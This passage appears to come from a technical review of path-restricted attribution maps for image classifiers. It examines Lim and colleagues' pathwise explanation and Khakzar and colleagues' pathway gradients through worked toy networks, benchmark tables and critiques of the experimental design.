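5. Stop once the path covers the chosen number of layers. If there are layers below it, use their full gradient, through every active unit.

An inactive unit contributes zero to every class, so its share is 1 divided by the number of classes. This share does not exceed the threshold, so the path contains only active units.

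The softmax compares classes, so it does not measure how much a unit raises the target score. Suppose there are three classes, "red fox", "husky" and "bell pepper", and the threshold is 0.33. A unit that contributes 2, 1 and 0 to them has an importance of 0.67 for "red fox". A unit that contributes −1, −3 and −3 lowers the fox score, but it lowers the other two more, so its importance is 0.79 and the algorithm ranks it higher. The map then shows only effects on the fox score, so this second unit appears as evidence against the fox. A path for "red fox" can therefore contain some of the opposing evidence that Lim and colleagues want to remove.

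The contribution in step 1, value times gradient, is a common measure of a unit's importance. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) compared it with their own measure, conductance, which is the part of integrated gradients that flows through a given unit. They switched off channels of an Inception network one at a time on 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far the class score fell. These falls correlated at 0.92 with value times gradient and 0.79 with conductance, but the researchers warn that the test is much like taking a gradient and so favours value times gradient. They also used each measure to pick five channels and trained classifiers on those channels alone. Over four sets of labels, accuracy was 57 per cent with value times gradient and 69 per cent with conductance.

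Value times gradient can also overstate a unit's contribution. If a later unit passes on only the amount above 1, a value of 1.01 adds 0.01 to the output but is assigned a contribution of 1.01.

The same experiments give some support to the idea that a few units matter most. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of 5,484 channels in total, was enough to change the predicted label. This shows that the prediction depended on those channels, but a path-restricted map relies on the stronger claim that the kept units can account for the prediction without the rest.

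Lim and colleagues also use the algorithm to split one explanation into several. If it selects two units in the top layer, they build a separate path down from each. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another highlighted an ear. They assume that units in the upper layers respond to recognisable features like these. The algorithm selects the lower units again for each path, so the resulting maps do not necessarily add up to the map of the joint path.

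Lim and colleagues state in the published paper's checklist that they did not analyse the algorithm's complexity. Step 2 requires every unit's contribution to every class, which could take a lot of computation. The first layer of VGG-16 alone has about 32 million of these contributions for ten classes, as in their main experiments, and 3.2 billion for the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet task.

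### Convolutional and residual networks

To apply the method to photographs, Lim and colleagues treat each convolution, together with any pooling that follows it, as one linear layer. They flatten its input and output into lists of numbers so the algorithm can keep or drop each unit separately. A complete path has a depth of 15 in VGG-16 and 17 in ResNet-18.

Depth strongly affects what the map leaves out. With a depth of 2 in VGG-16, the algorithm selects units only in the two fully connected layers at the top. In the 13 convolutional layers below, the map includes every active unit that connects to the selected ones, so most of the calculation is the same as for an all-unit map.

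At full depth, the width limits how many pixels can receive a score. Each first-layer unit in VGG-16 covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. If the path keeps at most w of these units, at most 9w of the 50,176 pixels can have a nonzero score, and covering the whole photograph takes at least 5,576 units. Part of the sharpness of a narrow complete path therefore comes from this limit, and would remain even if the units were badly chosen.

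In residual networks such as ResNet-18, a shortcut adds the unchanged input of each block to what the block's layers compute. Lim and colleagues show that the linear model of a complete path still has the same form as in VGG-16, because it includes only the terms that contain a switch from every hidden layer. A term that takes a shortcut has no switch for the layer it bypasses, so it is excluded. ResNet-18's eight blocks give 256 combinations of shortcuts taken and not taken, only one of which passes through every layer.

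The omitted routes may carry much of the signal. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found that most of the gradient in a 110-layer residual network came from routes 10 to 34 layers deep. *On residual network depth* (2025) still describes short routes as dominant. Short routes may dominate less in ResNet-18, which is much shallower, but a complete path excludes them however much signal they carry.

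### A network with two inputs

Lim and colleagues illustrate the method on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q, and one unit R in the second:

- P = −x₁ + x₂
- Q = x₁ + x₂ − 4
- R = ReLU(P) − ReLU(Q) + 2
- output = ReLU(R) − 1

A positive output indicates the positive class. At the input (1, 4), P is 3, Q is 1 and R is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4, so the output is 3. All three units are active.

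Lim and colleagues run the algorithm for the positive class with a depth of 2 and a width of 1. With two classes, the threshold is 0.5. R contributes 4 to the output and has an importance of 0.982, so it stays. P contributes 3 and has an importance of 0.953. Q contributes −1, because it enters R with a negative weight, and has an importance of 0.269. The path is therefore {P, R}. A width of 2 would give the same path, because Q falls below the threshold.

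These printed values do not match the printed formula, eᵃ/(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) for a contribution a, which gives 0.9997 for R, 0.998 for P and 0.119 for Q. The printed values fit the logistic function, eᵃ/(eᵃ + 1), instead. Both functions exceed 0.5 exactly when the contribution is positive, so the selection is the same.

The path has the same weights as P, (−1, 1), because P and R each pass their value on with a weight of 1. Multiplying each weight by its input gives the map (−1, 4).

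The full gradient also includes Q's contribution, −(1, 1), so it is (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−2, 0). Input × gradient also gives (−2, 0). The second entry is 0 because the second input raises P and Q by the same amount, and the two effects cancel.

For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), the integration path is (t, 4t) for t from 0 to 1. P is 3t, so it is active from the start. Q is 5t − 4, so it switches on only when t passes 0.8. R is active throughout. The gradient is (−1, 1) for the first 80 per cent of the path and (−2, 0) for the rest, so its average is (−1.2, 0.8). Multiplying by the inputs gives attributions of (−1.2, 3.2). These sum to 2, the difference between the output of 3 and the baseline's output of 1.

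The last method for comparison sets one input at a time to zero and measures how far the output falls. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use this as a simple benchmark in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. At (0, 4), P is 4, Q is 0 and the output is 5, so the first input has an effect of 3 − 5 = −2. At (1, 0), P and Q are both inactive and the output is 1, so the second input has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2.

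| Map at (1, 4), output 3 | First input | Second input | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | −2 | 0 | Each input's term in the local formula of the whole network |
| Pathwise explanation | −1 | 4 | Each input's term in the formula through P and R |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −1.2 | 3.2 | Each input's share of the change from the baseline |
| Setting one input to zero | −2 | 2 | The change in output when only that input goes |

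Conductance shows how the second and third rows relate. P is active along the entire integration path, so its share of integrated gradients is (−1, 4), the same as the path map. Q is active for only the last fifth of the path, and its share is (−0.2, −0.8). The two shares add up to the full integrated gradients map, (−1.2, 3.2). In this example, the pathwise explanation is therefore the integrated gradients map without the share from the opposing unit, Q. The two would no longer match if P switched on or off along the integration path.

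### Why the maps disagree

The maps disagree about the second input partly because they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes the response to a tiny change in the input, from global attribution, which describes an input's effect relative to a baseline. In their example, investments of x₁ and x₂ grow into a total of 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound adds far more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if someone puts £10,000 into the first and £100 into the second, the first accounts for £10,500 of the total and the second for £1,000.

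With the first input fixed at 1, the small network's output is 1 while the second input is below 1. The output then rises in step with the second input until both reach 3, and stays at 3 after that. When the second input is 4, its gradient is zero because a small change in it doesn't affect the output, but its whole contribution is 2 because it has raised the output from 1 to 3.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a zero score wrong in such cases. Their first axiom requires that if an image and the baseline differ in only one input and have different outputs, that input gets a non-zero score. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the input caused the entire rise. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network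 Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly concludes that plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity and are unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on a particular prediction.

The path map's score of 4 is wrong as a response to a small change, and it is twice the effect of removing the input. It is also too high for a network without Q, where the output would fall by 3, from 4 at (1, 4) to 1 at (1, 0), because P switches off when the second input falls below 1. The score is a term in a formula that holds at the image but not when the second input is zero, because P is inactive there.

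### The claim of greater consistency

Lim and colleagues use this network to argue that pathwise explanations are more consistent than unwrapping. They add the remaining biases, which total 1, to the linear model of each path. The result for path P is 3 + 1 = 4, which puts the input in the positive class. They say path Q puts the same input in the negative class, so an explanation that adds the two paths together combines evidence for opposite classes.

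The arithmetic for Q is slightly off. The linear model through Q is −x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is −1 at (1, 4), and adding 1 gives exactly 0, the boundary between the classes. Q does count against the positive class, and the argument requires only that the two paths push in opposite directions, not that they predict different classes.

A map through P alone is more one-sided, but the selection rule guarantees this here, because the algorithm selects units that favour the positive class and discards Q, which does not. It would do the same for an input that the network barely placed in the positive class. The network used both P and Q, just as it used both A and B in the earlier example, so the full gradient is accurate in showing mixed evidence.

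Changing the second input while keeping the first at 1 tests consistency more directly. The table gives the second input's score under each method.

| Second input | Output | Pathwise explanation | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | Setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 3.6 | 2 |

As the second input rises from 2 to 4, the path map's score rises smoothly from 2 to 4 because the map ignores Q. The input × gradient score drops from 3 to 0 when the second input passes 3, because Q switches on there. If consistency means that similar inputs should have similar maps, the pathwise explanation does better over this range. In a large network, the path map can also jump, because a small change in the image may alter the ranking of the units and push one out of the path.

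From 4 to 8, the output does not change, but the path score doubles. P and Q each grow by 4, and the map shows only the growth in P. The path score has no upper limit, so a pixel can score very high in a path map even though changing it would not affect the output.

The full gradient is better for detecting whether a small change matters. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that the gradient always succeeds if the change is small enough, while integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, may fail. The theorem on these failures covers methods whose scores add up to the change in output. The scores in path maps generally don't, but path maps can fail too, as in the small network.

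Lim and colleagues also looked at consistency across images of the same class by counting, for each class, how often the algorithm selected each unit over all the images in their ImageNet subset. Some units were in nearly every path and others in almost none. The frequent units differed between classes, even between "husky" and "red fox", which look similar. They call this a common path for each class and take it as further evidence that using a subset of units gives more consistent explanations than using all of them.

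The counts suggest that the selection is fairly stable within a class, but without a matching measurement for the all-unit methods, they don't show that those methods are less consistent. Some stability is likely even in an untrained network, because the weights from the top hidden layer to each class are the same for every image. Repeating the count on a network with random weights would help separate this effect from anything the network has learned.

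Sundararajan and colleagues require another kind of consistency, which they call implementation invariance. To satisfy it, an attribution method must give identical maps for any two networks whose outputs agree on every input, even if their internal structures differ. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function the network computes. A path map depends on the individual units, and adding two units to the small network shows how much this can matter.

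Suppose both new units compute 10x₁, and one enters R with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. They cancel for every input, so adding them doesn't change the output. But at (1, 4) the first unit contributes 10 to the output, more than P's 3, so with a width of 1 the algorithm selects it instead of P. The map changes from (−1, 4) to (10, 0). Training is unlikely to produce a pair that cancels exactly, but units that partly cancel are probably common in large networks, and a selection rule that scores units one at a time can favour one unit in such a pair.

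How serious this is depends on what the map should explain. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) notes that one can also consider attribution methods that depend on a model's implementation. A map meant to show how this particular network reached its output should be able to distinguish two networks that work differently inside. But a score of 10 for one network and −1 for its equivalent is hard to defend if the map is meant to show which pixels the output depends on.

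### The opposing path and the biases

At (1, 4), the output is the sum of three parts. The path through P contributes 3, the path through Q contributes −1, and the biases of R and the output contribute 2 − 1 = 1. The map through P adds up to 3, which equals the output only because the other two parts cancel. At (1, 8), the parts are 7, −5 and 1, so the output is still 3, but the map through P adds up to 7.

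The opposing path's map is (−1, −4). Adding it to (−1, 4) gives (−2, 0), the input × gradient map. The two path maps together therefore give the reader more information than the full gradient alone, but the usual single path map shows only the side that supports the class.

Biases are a problem for all-unit maps too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that the output of a ReLU network is exactly the sum of input × gradient and a bias part, which adds up each bias times the output's gradient with respect to that bias. In the small network, the bias part is 5, with 4 from Q, 2 from R and −1 from the output. Adding the −2 from input × gradient gives the output of 3.

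Srinivas and Fleuret report that, in practical networks, biases hidden in other operations are often much larger than the explicit ones. One such operation is batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages from training. ResNet-18 uses it throughout. Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that a map with one score per pixel cannot, in general, both depend only on the local linear formula and allow someone to recover the output from the map and the image. A linear formula with d inputs has d weights and a bias, so d scores cannot hold all of it.

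Path maps generally do neither. The ranking of units can change while every switch stays in place, so even the path weights can differ between two images with the same local formula. A path map also does not determine the output. If the output bias of the small network were −5 instead of −1, the output at (1, 4) would be −1 and the network would predict the negative class, but the path for the positive class and its map (−1, 4) would stay the same. For the negative class, R would have an importance of only 0.018, so the algorithm would keep no units and find no path for the predicted class.

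## Pathwise explanations against six other maps on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In the two-input network, we could work out every effect by hand and compare the path map with the results. Nobody can do this for a photograph and a network with millions of units, so Lim and colleagues relied on insertion and deletion scores and on pictures of the maps. The path map had the best insertion score in all three experiments. On deletion, it ranked third, second and fifth among the seven maps.

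### Networks, images and baselines

The main experiment used VGG-16 on a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, including red fox, husky, bell pepper, mantis and prison. Lim and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, changed its classifier to fit ten classes and trained it further on the subset. They then repeated the experiment with ResNet-18. For the third experiment, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. This network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, so a complete path has a depth of 4.

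The experiments compared the path map with saliency, input × gradient, integrated gradients, blur integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. These six maps were computed with two public software packages, and all seven were scored with the code that Petsiuk and colleagues released for RISE. Using standard code makes it less likely that a faulty implementation lowered the score of one of the six.

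However, they do not state which baseline image they used for integrated gradients or how they blurred images for its blurred version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the baseline image as one of five choices that define an attribution method, and argue that studies should report these choices along with the maps. A different baseline could change the scores of both methods.

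The most informative comparison is with input × gradient, because it differs from the path map only in which units the gradient passes through. The remaining maps also differ in other ways, so comparing their scores with the path map's does not isolate the effect of selecting units.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion.

| Map | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-18, insertion | ResNet-18, deletion | CIFAR-10, insertion | CIFAR-10, deletion |
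|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.822 | 0.255 | 0.580 | 0.210 | 0.518 | 0.198 |
| Input × gradient | 0.883 | 0.215 | 0.689 | 0.180 | 0.742 | 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 | 0.713 | 0.172 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 | 0.704 | 0.181 | 0.772 | 0.163 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.920 | 0.275 | 0.732 | 0.225 | 0.677 | 0.386 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.928 | 0.438 | 0.762 | 0.246 | 0.683 | 0.396 |
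| Pathwise explanation | 0.936 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.833 | 0.239 |

Compared with input × gradient, selecting units raised the insertion score by 0.053 on VGG-16, 0.116 on ResNet-18 and 0.091 on CIFAR-10. This is the best evidence in the paper that leaving units out can improve a map. But selecting units improved the deletion score by only 0.036 on VGG-16, made almost no difference to it on ResNet-18, and made it much worse on CIFAR-10, where it rose from 0.142 to 0.239.

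Integrated gradients, which uses all active units, also improves on input × gradient. On VGG-16 it gained 0.043 on insertion, about four fifths of the path map's gain. On CIFAR-10 it gained about half as much as the path map, and on ResNet-18 about a fifth. So the path map may improve on input × gradient partly by correcting a weakness of using the gradient at a single point, which averaging can also correct.

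The path map's lead over the best competitor was smaller than its lead over input × gradient. It beat Guided Grad-CAM by 0.008 on VGG-16 and by 0.043 on ResNet-18, and it beat integrated gradients by 0.043 on CIFAR-10. The VGG-16 margin may understate the improvement because scores on that model were close to the maximum of 1. Guided Grad-CAM was 0.072 below the maximum, and the path map closed about a ninth of that gap.

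Subtracting deletion from insertion combines the two tests into one score, which *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) reports for its own comparison of integrated-gradients methods. On VGG-16, the path map (0.757) and blur integrated gradients (0.756) are effectively tied. On ResNet-18, the path map is clearly ahead, with 0.626 against 0.541 for integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, it ranks fourth with 0.594, behind integrated gradients (0.642), blur integrated gradients (0.609) and input × gradient (0.600).

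Lim and colleagues state in their abstract that the method outperforms existing ones quantitatively. In all three experiments, it does so on insertion but not on deletion.

High insertion scores should also be read with some caution. On the ImageNet subset, Guided Grad-CAM came second on insertion with both networks, but it came last on deletion and fails the parameter randomisation test.

### The deletion result on CIFAR-10

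Lim and colleagues attribute the poor deletion score on CIFAR-10 to the size of the objects, which fill much of a 32 by 32 image. A path that reaches the lowest layers describes small areas of the image. The insertion test adds the pixels from such an area to a blank canvas, where little else affects the prediction. The deletion test removes the area, but the pixels around it remain and can still support the class.

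Lim and colleagues also report that the path map is competitive on deletion if they adjust the depth. This suggests that the low layers matter, but it doesn't confirm the role of object size. The other six maps were tested on the same images, and input × gradient had the best deletion score of all, so large objects alone cannot explain why the path map fell behind. Grouping photographs by how much of the frame the object fills could test the explanation, but they do not report such a test.

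Another possible reason is that a network often has more than one sufficient piece of evidence for a class. Suppose a classifier gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 if either the face or the tail is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. The image is divided into four equal parts, with the face in one, the tail in another and snow in the other two. A path map built from the unit for the face might rank the face first and the tail last. An all-unit map might also rank the face first, but put the tail second.

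| Ranking of the four parts | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Face, snow, snow, tail | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Face, tail, snow, snow | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Insertion does not distinguish the two maps, because the probability reaches 0.9 as soon as the face appears. The first map ranks the tail last, so in the deletion test the probability stays high almost throughout. A map that leaves out units can do poorly on deletion in this way whenever it includes one strong piece of evidence for the class and omits another. This may explain why the path map does better on insertion than on deletion, although no one has tested that explanation on these networks.

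### Coarse maps and fine maps

Lim and colleagues varied the depth and width of the path. Increasing the width had opposite effects at the smallest and largest depths.

A shallow path includes units only from the upper layers, where each unit responds to a large part of the image, so a few units are enough to cover all of it. Adding more made the maps worse, which Lim and colleagues attribute to less significant units entering the path. A deep path also includes units from the lowest layers, which respond only to small patches. Here a larger width could improve the best score, because more units cover more of the image.

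The bound from the previous section implies that a complete path of width 500 in VGG-16 can give nonzero scores to at most 4,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or 9 per cent. All the other pixels score exactly zero, so the map does not rank them. The insertion test restores every pixel, so much of its curve would depend on how the scoring code orders tied pixels.

The pictures show the same division. With the smallest depth and width, the maps showed roughly where the object was. At full depth, they highlighted smaller features, and the width affected which ones stood out. On CIFAR-10, the shallowest maps spread over the entire image, while the deepest emphasised parts of the object. The trends were the same for ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

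Leaving out more units does not always improve a map. Narrow paths did better at shallow depths, but at full depth a path could become too narrow to account for the image. So the sharpest map and the one with the highest insertion score may come from different settings. This matters for the comparison because Lim and colleagues do not state which width and depth produced the path map's scores in the table.

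In ResNet-18, a complete path excludes every route that takes a shortcut, so a high score for a complete path would suggest that those routes add little to a good map. A shallow path keeps all the routes through the lower layers, including the shortcuts there. Without the settings, the score of 0.805 could be for either kind of path.

### Eyes, ears and prison bars

The evidence that path maps show key features consists mainly of a few photographs. The first shows the fox from the previous section. Lim and colleagues traced its eyes and an ear to separate top-layer units.

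This is more specific than a single heatmap over the animal's head. It suggests that the classification had at least two components, and it links each to a unit that researchers could examine further. Input × gradient gives only one map for the class, which adds the components together. However, the comparison is not entirely fair to all-unit methods. The gradient of a single top-layer unit, computed through every active unit below it, might separate the eyes from the ear equally well. Such a map would show whether selecting units in the lower layers contributes anything, but Lim and colleagues do not report one.

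In the second example, a photograph of two huskies, one path highlighted the dog on the left and another the dog on the right. Lim and colleagues present this as a way to explain several objects in one image. The result is harder to reconcile with their assumption that top-layer units stand for features such as an eye, because both dogs belong to the same class and have the same features. The two top-layer units may instead respond to a husky at a particular position. Flipping the photograph from left to right would help distinguish these possibilities, because a unit tied to position would highlight whichever dog was now on its side.

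In the third example, the network misclassified a photograph of a mantis as a prison, with mantis as its second-ranked class. The algorithm can build a path for any class, so Lim and colleagues made a map for each of the two classes. The map for "prison" highlighted the background, which resembles prison bars, while the map for "mantis" highlighted a different region. They conclude that the resemblance caused the error and that the method can help find the causes of misclassifications.

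The explanation is plausible, and people want attribution maps for this kind of problem. But a map for "prison" will highlight any area where the algorithm finds units that favour the class. Covering or replacing the striped background would directly test whether the network then predicts "mantis", but Lim and colleagues do not report doing so. They also do not show what the six other methods highlight for "prison" in the same photograph, so the example does not establish that finding the cause requires a path.

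The counts of recurring units from the previous section are broader evidence. Lim and colleagues say that every class has such units in every layer, but their plots cover only two layers and three of the ten classes. Judging by the layer numbers, these are probably the two fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16. Units can recur more easily there than in a convolutional layer, where each unit belongs to one position. A fox's ear in the upper left corner activates different units from one in the middle, even within the same channel.

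Lim and colleagues do not measure sharpness or localisation in these examples, for instance by reporting each map's entropy or Gini index, or how often its highest point falls on the object. They also do not say how they chose the photographs or how many they examined, and they did not ask people to judge the maps. The pictures show that path maps can separate parts of an object, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more often than with other methods.

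Even a clear picture of the eyes would not show whether the network could classify the image from the eyes alone. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested another image classifier by keeping only the region highlighted by Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and masking the rest of the image. The network's confidence fell by an average of 97.40 per cent. The paper concluded that the sharper maps were less faithful because they left out context that the network used. A map showing only a fox's eyes and ears could also leave out such context.

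### Margins, settings and missing tests

Lim and colleagues confirm in the published paper's checklist that they do not provide error bars. They also do not state how many images they used for the scores. These omissions matter most for VGG-16, where the lead on insertion is 0.008.

If the difference between two maps' insertion scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, the standard error of the average difference is 0.01 with 100 images, which is larger than the lead on VGG-16. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, so ten classes would provide 500 images and reduce the standard error to about 0.0045. The lead would then be 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The lead of 0.043 in the other two experiments would be more than four standard errors even with 100 images. These figures depend on the assumed variation, but the results on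 ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 are probably much more reliable than the one on VGG-16.

The choice of width and depth may also have favored the path map. If Lim and colleagues chose the setting with the best insertion score on the same images they used for the comparison, they tried many settings for the path map but perhaps only one for each competitor. If ten settings were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best score would exceed the true value by about 0.008 on average, which is the entire lead on VGG-16. The bias would be smaller if the scores tended to rise and fall together, as they might on the same photographs.

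Lim and colleagues may not have chosen the settings in this way. In the checklist they answer "yes" when asked whether they include the hyperparameters and how they chose them, but the paper does not identify the setting behind each score. For CIFAR-10, they say that adjusting the depth makes the deletion score competitive, yet the score in the table is only fifth of seven, so they seem not to have chosen that setting for its deletion score. Choosing the settings on one group of images and computing the scores on another would remove the doubt.

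Lim and colleagues also leave out a few details of the scoring. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that the reference image, the way of replacing pixels and the step size together determine what an insertion or deletion score measures. Lim and colleagues mention a blank image for insertion, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred one. Lim and colleagues also do not say how they ranked pixels with negative scores. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* gives separate results for maps ranked by absolute value and maps that keep only positive scores. Ranking by absolute value puts strong evidence against the class near the top, which could matter a great deal for a method meant to keep supporting and opposing evidence apart.

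The seven maps don't include a random ordering either, so we can't tell how much of each score is due to the map. The sign-language study included one and reported its number of test images, 200. On its network, random ordering scored 0.605 for insertion and 0.211 for deletion, compared with 0.888 and 0.081 for Grad-CAM. If random ordering gave a similarly high insertion score on the ten-class VGG-16, a large part of the path map's 0.936 would come from how easy the images are to recognise. The differences between maps would still matter, but the scores themselves would be less impressive.

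The choice of competitors leaves several questions open:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation is missing, although Lim and colleagues discuss related work on it. Some of its rules also separate supporting from opposing evidence, and they do so without discarding units.
- Plain Grad-CAM is missing. Guided Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score in every experiment, but that may be due to the guided backpropagation map that it is multiplied by. In the tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, plain Grad-CAM came close to RISE on deletion.
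- RISE is missing as a map, even though its code computed the scores.
- There is no other path-restricted map, so the experiments cannot show whether this selection rule is better than any other. Khakzar and colleagues had published such a method three years earlier and had tested it with parameter randomisation and remove-and-retrain as well as by removing pixels.

A random selection of units would have been as useful a comparison as another method. Lim and colleagues could have randomly chosen the same number of active units in each layer and computed the map with the same formula. If that map had scored nearly as well as the pathwise map, the improvement over input × gradient would have come from using fewer units, regardless of which ones. A much lower score would have shown that the selection rule finds units that matter.

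They also did not run the parameter randomisation test. It is especially relevant here because the path map multiplies its weights by the image, which can preserve an object's outline even when the weights are random. The map might also change little because the algorithm always looks for units that favour the class and would find some even in a random network. It might still pass, because randomising would change both the units the algorithm selects and the weights along the path.

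### Later work

Lim and colleagues presented the paper at the AISTATS conference and released it as a preprint about a year later, in June 2025, reporting the same scores. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the results or published a later paper testing the pathwise map on other networks or datasets. Lim and colleagues have published their code, so repeating the comparison with error bars and stated settings should be feasible.

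Other researchers have obtained strong insertion scores by searching for them directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into 64 regions and builds on a greedy search, which at each step adds the remaining region that raises the class probability most. On correctly classified ImageNet images with ResNet-101, the greedy search alone gave an insertion score of 0.841 and a deletion score of 0.130. Starting the search from a well-chosen set of eight regions slightly improved insertion, to 0.848, but slightly worsened deletion, to 0.142.

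These numbers are not comparable with those for the path map, because the network, number of classes and region size all differ. Gu and colleagues also do not list the pathwise explanation among their baselines. Still, their results change how a high insertion score should be interpreted. The greedy search needs about 4,000 runs of the network per image, but it requires no access to the hidden units and targets the quantity that insertion measures. Such a search is the more direct approach for someone who only wants the regions that restore the prediction fastest. A path map could still have the advantage of linking the highlighted pixels to particular units, as in the example of the fox's eyes and ear.

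## Gradients through the units that contribute most

Khakzar and colleagues presented pathway gradient at the CVPR conference in 2021, three years before Lim and colleagues published the pathwise explanation. The method produces a path-restricted map by taking the gradient only through the units that contribute most to a class score. Khakzar and colleagues started by criticizing an older way of finding important units, which was to prune the network for each image.

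### Finding a path by pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network while keeping its output roughly the same. Engineers mostly use it to make networks smaller. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, used it to explain single predictions. Their method, distillation guided routing, gives each channel a gate, which is a number that multiplies the channel's output. For a given image, it looks for the gates λ that minimise

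L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + γ · Σ|λ|

The first term is smallest when the gated network gives the same class probabilities as the original one. The second pushes the gates towards zero, with γ set at 0.05. The search runs for 30 steps and begins with the full network, with all gates at 1. Gates cannot be negative, but they can rise above 1 to compensate for channels that have dropped out. The method keeps the step with the lowest total among those that leave the predicted class unchanged. If no step does, it keeps every channel.

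On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the method kept an average of 13.5 per cent of the channels in VGG-16. Two simpler methods, which removed the channels with the smallest weights or the smallest activations, still had about 89 per cent of the channels when the prediction changed. The method preserves the predicted class by design, so top-5 accuracy is more informative. This measure, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones, fell only from 89.99 to 88.54 per cent.

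Wang, Su and colleagues also switched off selected channels in the otherwise intact network. Switching off the 1 per cent of selected channels with the largest gates, about five of VGG-16's roughly 4,000 channels, lowered accuracy by 33.84 percentage points from 70.79 per cent. The largest gates therefore mark channels that the original network depends on.

### Inactive units in pruned paths

The pruning objective compares only the outputs of the original and pruned networks. Khakzar and colleagues point out that a pruned network can reach the same output through a different calculation. Removing an active unit changes the input to the next layer, which can activate a unit that was inactive for the image.

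Take an invented network in which unit A responds to a fox's face and unit B to snow. For one photograph, A has a value of 3 and B has a value of 2. The next layer and the class score are:

- C = A − 1
- D = B − A
- class score = ReLU(C) + ReLU(D)

C is 2 and D is −1, so the score is 2 and comes entirely from the face. If pruning removes A, C falls to −1 and switches off, while D rises to 2 and switches on, so the score is still 2. The path through B and D satisfies the pruning objective perfectly, but a map drawn through it would highlight the snow instead of the face.

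To measure how often this happens, Khakzar and colleagues extracted paths from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a greedy pruning algorithm that repeatedly removes the unit with the least effect on the score until 10 per cent of the units remain. About 69 per cent of the units it kept had been inactive on the original image. However, they designed this algorithm to find irrelevant paths, so it never removes a unit that is currently inactive. An ordinary pruning algorithm would remove such units first. The 69 per cent therefore shows what the objective permits, but is little evidence of what pruning usually does.

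For distillation guided routing, the figure was about 8 per cent. The paths drifted further from the originally active units when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at 1. Wang, Su and colleagues did not discuss the role of the starting value, but their choice of 1 seems to have kept most of their paths close to the original calculation. The 8 per cent may not apply exactly to their version, which has one gate per channel, because Khakzar and colleagues describe the method with one gate per unit.

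Khakzar and colleagues also restricted the network to each path and generated an image that maximised the class score. For a photograph of figs, the network with all its active units produced an image similar to the photograph. Paths selected by contribution produced only the figs, even with 98 per cent of the units left out. Most pruned paths produced images that looked like noise, although the routing paths with gates starting at 1 were again an exception. These results come from only a few photographs, but they agree with the counts of inactive units.

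### Scoring units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting units by their contribution to the class score, which they measure in two ways. The cheaper measure, NeuronMCT, is value times gradient without the sign:

c = |a · ∂S/∂a|

Here a is the unit's output and S is the class score. The product approximates how much the score would change if the unit's output became zero. The second measure, NeuronIntGrad, applies integrated gradients to units instead of pixels:

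c = a · ∫₀¹ ∂S(αa)/∂a dα

It raises the outputs from zero to their actual values in 50 steps and averages the gradient along the way. The printed formula scales a single unit. But Khakzar and colleagues rely on the contributions in each layer adding up to the change in the score, and this generally requires scaling the whole layer together. On that reading, the fox network gives these contributions:

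| Unit | Value before the ReLU | NeuronMCT | NeuronIntGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (face) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B (snow) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures select A and C. Removing A from the network would leave the score at 2, because D would replace A's contribution, so a strict removal test would give A no credit. In this example, the approximation identifies the source of the score better than the removal effect it approximates.

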